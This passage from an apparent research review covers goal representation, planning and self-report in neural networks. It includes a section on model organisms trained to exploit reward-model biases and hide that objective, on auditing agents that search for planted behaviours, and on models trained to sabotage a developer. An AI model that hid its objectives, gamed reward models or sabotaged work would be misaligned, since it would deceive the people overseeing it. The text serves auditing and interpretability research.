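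Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the evidence is weaker for more distant moves. Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good continuations a probability of about one half. When Cruz disrupted the activations on the square where one continuation's third move would land, the probability of the other continuation's first move often rose. The network therefore takes later moves from both lines into account. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and the experiment does not show what standard the network uses to prefer one line to another.

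The network can represent a correct line and still choose another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would make if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer, but another move overtook it by the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and disrupting those representations still lowered the winning move's probability.

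In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. Getting these ratings requires running the network again on each resulting position, which does not happen when it picks a move in a single run. The network can therefore rate the better position higher when it evaluates both, yet still choose the move that leads to the worse one.

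Most of the forgotten moves were sacrifices or attacks, and the network usually replaced them with quiet ones. Sandmann and colleagues found that its later layers increasingly favour moves that keep its king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. When they steered the activations to put less weight on reducing threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 more and failed 129 it had solved before. This is good evidence that a preference for safe play overrides the line the network has worked out, although the team did not determine how the network implements that preference.

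Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the network's training targets on these positions. On average, it put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, which suggests that training did not favor safe moves there. They think that caution helps in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it doesn't. When the full engine plays, its search uses the value estimates, and with enough search it recovers the forgotten moves.

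## Goals and plans inside language-model agents

Training fixed a single task for each of the Sokoban and chess networks. A language model acting as an agent usually gets its task from the prompt, so with the same weights it may search for a route through a maze in one conversation and for a bug in a program in the next. An experimenter can therefore vary the goal for an interchange intervention by changing a few words, which makes part of the problem easier.

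Training also gives a model dispositions that the prompt doesn't mention, and these may add to the stated goal or compete with it. Because they are present in every run, copying activations between runs cannot isolate them, just as it could not isolate the maze mouse's standing goal. Some of the studies below trace a goal from the prompt through a model's activations, while others train a known disposition into a model and test whether anyone can find it.

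### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids drawn in text. Each prompt showed the whole grid, with one symbol per square, and asked for the next move on a shortest route to the goal. The model wrote out its reasoning and then answered up, down, left or right. It attempted each of 300 random grids ten times, and the team compared its moves with the shortest routes. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes without loops.

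About 97% of moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. All moves were optimal on open floors, compared with 67% in mazes without loops. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or exchanging start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to success or accuracy. This is evidence against a simple directional habit, such as drifting to the right, although a small effect could have gone undetected.

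The team kept the whole maze visible because failures in gradually revealed mazes are hard to interpret. In such mazes, GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking both walked into dead ends they had already seen, and an agent that does this may lack either the goal or the ability to reach it.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the team removed the door, the model still picked up the now-useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without the key (71.4% against 75.5%).

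Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt's wording may also be part of the cause, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model may have been applying that instruction where it served no purpose. Calling the same symbol a stone would help separate the two explanations.

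### A blurred map and a short plan

To find out what the model represented, the team recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square and predicted what was there. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

A small neural-network probe correctly identified about 76% of squares in 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39% for a linear probe. It nearly always recognised the goal's square, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal and often missed walls. Its best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

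The decoded maps explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, as if the model had acted sensibly on an inaccurate map. But the real grid still accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded map did (87% against 83%), so the probe must have missed some information that the model used.

Another probe was used to test for plans. It predicted up to ten moves at once, so that no prediction could depend on an earlier one. It predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases from activations before the reasoning and in 66.5% from activations after it. However, it predicted the first five moves all correctly more often from the activations before the reasoning, in 7.3% of cases. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning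 shifts the model's representations from the layout of the maze towards the choice of the next move.

The evidence for longer plans is weak. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in a straight line, so a probe that could decode only the next move could do better by repeating it. A powerful probe might also compute a route from the goal's position. The team tested for this by varying the probe's size. Larger probes were not consistently better, which suggests that the probe was not solving the maze itself.

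Even perfect probes would not show whether the model uses the map or the plan, because the goal's location is in the input and the activations may simply retain it. The team began testing this with pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right in both. They copied activations from one run into the other, either at the grid symbols or at the positions the probes had used. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once changed it, whether at the grid symbols or at the last position before the answer. When the same move was right in both grids, copying left the answer unchanged in all 144 cases.

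The successful swaps are weaker evidence than they look. Overwriting the grid symbols in every layer is much like showing the model a different grid. Overwriting the last position before the answer may only replace a move the model has already chosen, which in the gem task would change the action rather than the goal. Neither swap isolates a representation of the goal's position that the model combines with the rest of the maze.

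### Acting against available information

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a fixed 9-by-9 maze with a key and a door. They compared each move with the best move according to the model's own apparent beliefs and preferences:

1. Probes estimate how probable each state is according to the model's activations. A state consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open.
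2. Inverse reinforcement learning assigns each state a value, chosen so that moves to higher-valued states are the ones the model tends to make.
3. For each possible move, the researchers average the value of the resulting state over the probabilities from step 1. The *belief-action gap* is the highest of these averages minus the average for the move the model made.

In a constructed example, going up has an expected value of 3.95 and going right has 2.47, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48. Over 3,194 real decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The probes' estimate of the state became less certain after reasoning. By this measure, reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its preferences without making it more certain of where it was. But the fitted values are a poor guide to those preferences,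 since they predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing.

Some other findings do not rely on these values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when the researchers asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to answer. The preferred move changed about six times on average before it settled, typically halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had usually settled about 500 tokens earlier. Changes of preference rarely coincided with a corrected belief. The accuracy of the model's reports about its situation changed in only 14 of 682 cases.

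Okcu and colleagues then used the activations at roughly the last twelve tokens before each interruption to predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. They also tried to change the move by editing the text or these activations.

| Edit | Cases in which the model switched to the intended move |
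|---|---|
| Reasoning from a different decision, cut near its end | 68.9% |
| One added sentence asserting that the second-favourite move is correct | 62.5 to 100%, lowest when the model was most confident |
| Steering along a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Steering along a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few dimensions of the activations with those from another decision | None |
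| Replacing all activations in the twelve-token window | 20.8% |

The model therefore acts on the content of its reasoning text, even when someone else inserted it. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect depended on the added sentence's content.

The failure of steering is much harder to interpret. The readout predicted how settled the model's choice was, not which move it favoured, so its success gave little reason to expect steering there to select a particular move. The readout was also non-linear, whereas steering adds the same vector every time. Finally, the edits covered at most twelve tokens, while the reasoning before a decision typically ran to about 1,500. The model could still use the rest, much as the maze mouse could still find the cheese using channels that an edit had left unchanged.

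The team also had no steering direction known to work in this model, which would have shown that their procedure could succeed. So they conclude only that these edits did not control the move. Better-chosen edits sometimes work, as they did in *Represented but Not Used*.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between decoding and steering in models that write stories. The researchers sorted events by whether the event changes a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world, and could predict the types of at least the next four events from the activations of four models. The activations were reliably more informative than the text written so far for the next event, but not reliably for later ones. The same comparison would be useful in mazes. The researchers then steered two models along the direction that predicted a change in a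 relationship. In OLMo, steering one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. In Gemma, where the next event was at least as easy to predict as in OLMo, strong steering in either direction lowered the share and often ruined the text.

### Looking for a planted objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted an objective in a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku and had other researchers look for it. The objective concerned *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it with some changes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It had three stages:

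1. The model trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. According to one of them, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate.
2. Further training favoured answers that exploited these biases, but the researchers held five of them back.
3. The model then learned to conceal its objective from people who questioned it.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the original model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, used prompts designed to get around the concealment, and examined activations with *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

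One way around the concealment is to have the model continue a third-person text about the assistant, beginning with the root cause of its strange behaviour. This revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples from the original model but almost never worked on the replication. Searching the training data is more direct, but it shows what the model learned from, so a team can succeed without discovering how the model comes to put chocolate in a recipe.

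AI agents have since taken on the auditors' role. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success again depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data.

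*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could identify a model's planted behaviour without access to its training data. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent limited to ordinary conversation with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or edit activations helped the agent with some models and made it less successful with others.

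The training method also had a large effect on success. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how easily auditors would find an objective that emerged in ordinary training.

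### One objective or fifty habits

An auditor who names the planted objective has described the model correctly, but the model may not use that objective to choose its answers. It could have learned roughly fifty separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, or it could have learned to give whatever answers it predicts reward models will score highly, using what it learned about them from its training documents. Only the second would be the operative objective that the researchers meant to plant.

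The five held-back biases help to distinguish these possibilities, because habits learned from the rewarded answers would not cover them. The replicated model exploited them more often after training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. A copy trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-back ones less. This pattern is consistent with a set of habits, but Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have let through answers in which a held-back bias could have been used but was not. Imitating those answers would teach the model to avoid that bias.

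The model's exploitation of the held-back biases does not prove that it has a single objective. The documents attribute the biases to the same invented Oxford study, so rewarding some of them could have strengthened a tendency to act out all of them, whether or not reward models would score them highly.

A stricter test uses preferences that were in none of the documents. The researchers showed the model several news articles. One article revealed a new preference, for example for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. They then asked the model about an unrelated article. A model that aims to please reward models should use bullet points more often when the preference was attributed to reward models. Like Højmark and colleagues' experiments, this tests whether behaviour follows a belief about the grader. In the original model,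 the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the replication it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

The activations provide some evidence of a common mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature in the replication that is active when the model inserts a country's population, recommends films or urges people to vote, and also when it reads the documents about the biases. But the feature also responds to chemistry, and the team reports only when it is active. If suppressing it stopped all these behaviours and left the model's other abilities intact, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger. To show that the cause is an objective, researchers would also have to change the model's representation of what reward models score highly and see its answers change to match.

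Newer methods have mostly recovered the individual biases. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose scores differ between a model and its fine-tuned version, and picked out "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate", each tied to one bias. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes models describe behaviours they have learned. With it, the replication reported 16 of the 52 biases, including one the researchers had held back, but never said it was trying to score well with reward models. This is only weak evidence against a single objective, because the add-on had learned to report one behaviour per model. A confession would not have settled the matter, since the ordinary Llama model also said it had a hidden objective when asked in *Did you lie?* (2026).

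The evidence for an operative objective is stronger in the original model, because new information about reward models changed what it did. A collection of related habits explains the replication's behavior nearly as well. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, and a blind audit correctly identified all three. Habit seems to play a part in these models too, since they sometimes sabotaged other people's coding tasks in a similar format, which a goal of harming Anthropic would not explain.

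## Predicting behaviour in situations outside the training data

Knowing a network's operative objective should help most in new situations, where objectives that fitted its past behaviour equally well start to predict different behaviour. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, starting with agents whose apparent goal turned out not to be their actual one.

### A coin at the end of the level

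CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Only the coin earned a reward, and it always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

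An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.5%. The small difference does not necessarily mean that the agent was pursuing coins, since it was also better at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with one that could not see the coin. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often, so it may have kept a weak tendency to move towards coins.

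In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves and earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for such goals to lead to different behaviour later. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, because otherwise it would fail there without pursuing any goal. A goal other than the intended one must also correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. These conditions don't determine which goal the agent learns, but the researchers expect it to be one that is easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often.

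Another of their games illustrates the second reason. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

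When the researchers placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent ran past it much less often. Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate rewards from unlabelled images of the new levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose the coin reward after seeing an example of each, and an agent trained further on that reward got the coin in 71.7% of test levels.

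### The value estimate and the wall

Looking inside the CoinRun agent could have misled an observer. Across 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that the network's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. An observer who took the estimate to be the agent's goal would still have correctly predicted that the agent would ignore the coin.

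The network's value estimate was highest when the character was touching the end wall, so an observer relying on it would have expected the agent to stay there. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. The description "go right" predicted the agent's behaviour better than the network's own value estimate did.

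The researchers trained this agent with PPO, so its policy did not use the value estimate to choose moves, and the estimate did not have to match them.

### A known goal and unknown beliefs

An observer who correctly identifies an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its next choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments and wants patients to recover. An observer knows this goal and has seen how patients fare under each treatment, but may not be able to predict which one the AI will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

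Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which already have blood pressure at that level. The AI relies on a *world model*, its internal account of what causes what. Two such models make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed, but different predictions about what the second drug would do to the other three kinds of patient.

| Kinds of patient | Kinds that recover with A | Kinds that recover with B |
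|---|---|---|
| Two already at the level | 2 | 1 |
| Other three, without the second drug | 1 | 1 |
| Other three, with the second drug, first model | 2 | 0 |
| Other three, with the second drug, second model | 0 | 3 |

Without the second drug, A helps three of the five kinds of patient and B helps two, so the AI prescribes A. If everyone takes the second drug, the first model gives A an expected utility of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the second model gives A 0.4 and B 0.8. An AI with the first model would then continue to prescribe A, and an AI with the second would switch to B, even though both have the same objective and identical past behaviour.

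Here the observer knows the objective but not the agent's beliefs. In the locked-door case, the observer did not know the reward, so the ambiguity was between shaped rewards. The observer would learn nothing new from finding a representation of "make the patient recover" inside the network, and would need to find out what the network predicts about blood pressure.

The main theorem of Bellot and colleagues assumes that the agent always takes the decision its world model rates best, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the agent was observed. If an intervention then fixes a variable such as blood pressure, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if the same alternative is better in every world model that fits the observations. Otherwise, for any alternative, there are two models that fit the observations equally well but disagree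 about which of the two decisions is better.

To apply the theorem, the observer assumes the worst about every unseen case. In the example, A might help only two of the five kinds of patient while B helped four, so A's advantage could be as low as −0.4. B might help only one kind while A helped all five, so B's advantage could be as low as −0.8. The observer therefore can't rule out either treatment. If instead nine in ten patients were at the observed level, and A helped all of those and B half of them, A would help at least 90% of all patients and B at most 55%, so the observer could rule out B.

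Bellot and colleagues also show how the range of possible advantages changes with what the observer and the agent know:

- It can narrow if the observer has watched the agent in several environments.
- If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, past behaviour rules out nothing.
- If the agent pursues its own notion of health, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries as healthy, the lower limits fall to −0.64 for A and −0.82 for B. If nothing connects its notion of health to real recovery, past behaviour again rules out nothing.

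These results apply to an ideal agent. A network that had learned to keep prescribing A whatever happened to blood pressure would violate the assumptions, and might be easier to predict for that reason.

### Choices between unfamiliar objects

Fitting an objective to behaviour works much better when the observer has already seen the agent act outside its training data. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to walk through small random mazes to an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained with a single goal. The other 96 were copies of these twelve, each trained in a second stage with one of eight goals.

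These agents had only seen one object at a time. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. Training had not rewarded any choice between two objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically.

For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and turned the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing the first object, as Patel and colleagues did with pairs of texts. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices in the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers nearly 300 agents, including additional ones that Brown and Young trained with a distracting object in the maze.

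This is strong evidence for behavioural fitting, since 24 scores per agent predicted most of its choices without any examination of the network's internals. But the scores came from other choices between two objects. The routes an agent took during training would have been much less informative, because "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to whatever object is there" all fit an agent that walks to a red cross in an otherwise empty maze. Mini and colleagues' regression had the same advantage, because they fitted it to mazes with the cheese outside the training block. The held-out pairs were also new combinations of objects that already had scores, so the result doesn't show how well the scores would predict behaviour after another kind of change, such as a locked door between the agent and the object it prefers.

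### Predicting preferences from training history

Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour, and crosses mattered most. The agents' preferences also depended on how they had been trained. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less. For example, an agent that learned to reach another red object before training on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

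Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a method called *latent policy gradients*, which simulates how a few values change during training. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a value that starts at 0, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until they sum to 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
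|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At the start of the second stage, a red cross is worth 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the 0.5 needed to bring its value to 1, and half of that increase goes to red. By the end, a red diamond is worth 1.25 and a red cross is worth 1, so this simplified agent would prefer its old goal to its latest one.

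The full method also estimates how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others. It uses 57 parameters in total for all 298 agents, whereas each network has 4.8 million weights. Given an agent's training history, it predicted the preferred object in 79 to 88% of pairs, depending on how the researchers treated attempts in which the agent reached neither object. These percentages are for the agents the researchers used to fit the method, but the fit was almost as good for training histories they held out.

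In a harder test, the method was fitted only to agents with one stage of training and then used to predict the choices of agents with two. Its average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choice probabilities, was 0.185. The error was 0.378 when all choices were assigned equal probabilities, 0.264 when the method considered only the last goal, and 0.202 when it ignored the order of the stages. Knowing which goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered more than knowing their order.

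Training history is therefore useful evidence, and using it does not require recording the new agent's behaviour or inspecting its activations. The study covers one architecture and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. The method also had to learn from other agents' off-distribution choices before it could make predictions.

### Reading a reward from probabilities or activations

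Researchers can compare a reward derived from a language model's choices with one derived from its activations. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of reward model from the same language models and trained them on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

An *explicit* reward model has a separate output that turns the activations h for a prompt x and an answer y into a score:

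r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here u is a list of learned weights. An *implicit* reward model has no such output. Its score depends on how much more probable the answer has become during training:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the trained language model, π₀ is the model before this training, and β is a constant.

In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

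Razin and colleagues argue that the implicit models fail because they depend on particular words. Suppose "Yes" is a preferred answer. Training raises its probability, which makes other answers less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. The probability of "Certainly" can fall a lot, because the model might well have used it in the same place. The explicit score depends on activations instead. "Yes" and "Certainly" mean nearly the same thing and tend to produce similar activations, so raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

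The implicit models weren't worse in every test. These are the average accuracies for six language models trained on preferences about general conversation:

| Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New answers of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit models did better on mathematics and programming. They reject the explanation that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. One test used routes that should visit every point of a network once and return to the start. An implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce any.

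The paraphrase experiment measured how well each score matched people's preferences, not how well it predicted what the language model would do, so it does not show that internal evidence predicts behaviour better than behavioural evidence does. The explicit score comes from an additional output that a language model would not use when writing, while the implicit score is a direct function of what the model is likely to write. If training has made "Certainly" less probable, a low implicit score correctly reflects that change in the policy, even though it is a poor measure of what people prefer.

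### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare two teams' predictions of what networks do in new situations. It could work as follows:

1. The organisers train many networks on tasks in which several goals earn the same reward. They vary the starting weights, architecture and order of training so that the networks later behave differently off-distribution.
2. The behavioural team receives records of what each network did in situations like those in training. The internal team receives the same records, along with the weights and the activations in those situations.
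3. Both teams practise on a separate set of networks whose off-distribution behaviour they can see.
4. For each remaining network, both teams write down a probability for every possible choice in the new situations. The organisers then run the networks and score the predictions.
5. The organisers repeat the test, now showing the behavioural team a few off-distribution choices by each network. This measures how many such choices are worth as much as access to the internals.

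The internal team must not run the networks, or copies of them, on the test situations. Otherwise it could predict every choice by observing it, without learning anything about the networks' goals. Developers can't test an agent in every situation it will meet, so a useful prediction can't depend on running the agent there first.

A third team should receive only the training histories, since Brown and Young's results suggest that predictions based on these would be hard to beat. The internal team should also report separate predictions from the goal alone and from the goal together with the network's apparent beliefs. Bellot and colleagues' example shows why the two could differ. Finally, the organisers should check by intervention whether each goal representation affects the network's choices, so that they can compare how well operative objectives and information that a probe can only decode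 predict behaviour. Most existing interventions, including the edits that redirected the maze mouse, test how well researchers can control a network, not how well they can predict its behaviour without intervening.

A brief search found no published experiment that makes this comparison for goals. The closest ones concern correct answers and classification rules. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict whether a language model's answers will be right. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits, and the questions were then changed, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the variables that the model relied on for familiar questions. For each new question, they copied these variables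 into runs on familiar questions and checked whether the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new one.

On familiar questions, this method was about as good as using the model's confidence in its answer. On changed questions, it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, including confidence and probes chosen without regard to causal role. This is good evidence that causally relevant information remains useful when conditions change. But the method requires running the model on the new question, so it evaluates an answer the model has already given rather than predicting the answer in advance.

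Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used networks' activations on familiar inputs to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets, while another also requires the brackets to be properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all the networks classified such strings with at least 99% accuracy. The rules give different results for a string such as ")(", which has equally many opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

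On strings of this kind, the networks fell into groups that mostly followed one rule or the other. A smaller group based their answers only on the first bracket, although they did not use that shortcut on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then examined *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each position in its input. In some networks, certain heads tracked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. The attention patterns also allowed better predictions than training settings, such as the number of layers, did alone.

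Here the networks' internals provided information that their nearly identical answers on familiar strings did not. But disabling the heads showed that some types suppressed the nesting rule instead of supporting it. A representation can therefore be a reliable sign of what a network will do without producing that behaviour. Researchers could use such a sign to predict a new network's behaviour if that network resembles those in which the sign proved reliable, but to change the behaviour they would still have to find what produces it.

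## What language models say about their own objectives

Unlike the maze agents, a language model can answer questions about what it is pursuing. A *faithful* self-report matches what the model does. A *grounded* self-report is caused by the same internal state that causes the behaviour it describes, so changing that state would change both. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use "introspection" only for reports with both properties.

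Suppose a model that books hotels says it cares most about quiet, and its bookings bear this out. The report is faithful, but the model could have produced it without drawing on whatever made it choose:

- It may have used common sense. Most guests want a quiet room, so quiet is a good guess.
- It may have looked at its earlier choices in the same conversation and drawn the conclusion that any observer would.
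- It may have a stored fact about itself. Training could have taught it to describe itself as fond of quiet separately from teaching it to book quiet hotels.

People can also describe their own thinking correctly without introspecting. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, imagine someone who correctly guesses that they are using a certain mental shortcut, but only because they have read that people generally use it. Morris and Plunkett expect a model's self-reports to be more reliable in situations unlike its training data if the internal states they describe cause them, since training cannot supply a stored fact for every situation.

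### Preferences learned from choices alone

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious behaviour. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could then report their new attitude to risk, although the prompt contained no hint of it. But training on examples of gambling might directly make a model more likely to call itself risk-seeking, just as it directly makes the model more likely to gamble. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that the behaviour and the report might be "two different effects of the same training data".

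Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more detailed reports. They invented 100 tasks in which a character chooses between two options, such as Macbeth buying a condo. The options differ in five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight w between −100 and 100. The character takes the option with the higher score:

score = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + w₅ · x₅

Each x is the attribute's value on a common scale, say from 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 50 for natural light, and two condos are equal on every other attribute. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.6 scores −72 + 30 = −42, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.3 scores −16 + 15 = −1. Macbeth therefore buys the condo with the lower ceiling and less light, which we would not predict from common sense.

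The experiment had four steps:

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training data.
2. Each model made 50 new choices per character, each in a separate context. A logistic regression estimated the weights that the model was actually using.
3. In further separate contexts, the model saw two options and reported how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without choosing. The team averaged ten such reports per character.
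4. The team then fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half.

These are the resulting correlations:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices and weights the team had set | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights used in choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
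| Reports by the original model and weights used by the fine-tuned one | 0.10 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field. Because the weights are random, a model cannot guess them from common sense, as the original models' reports confirm. Because the contexts are separate, it cannot infer them from its earlier choices. But the design does not rule out that the model is reporting a stored fact. Fine-tuning may have taught the model both to avoid high ceilings when choosing for Macbeth and that Macbeth dislikes them. If the report comes from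 the stored fact, fine-tuning has changed the report without acting through the tendency it describes, which Morris and Plunkett call *causal bypassing*. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the training taught a general skill, but the models could now also use common sense. A model asked which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer can guess what he would like, choose based on that guess, and then report the same guess.

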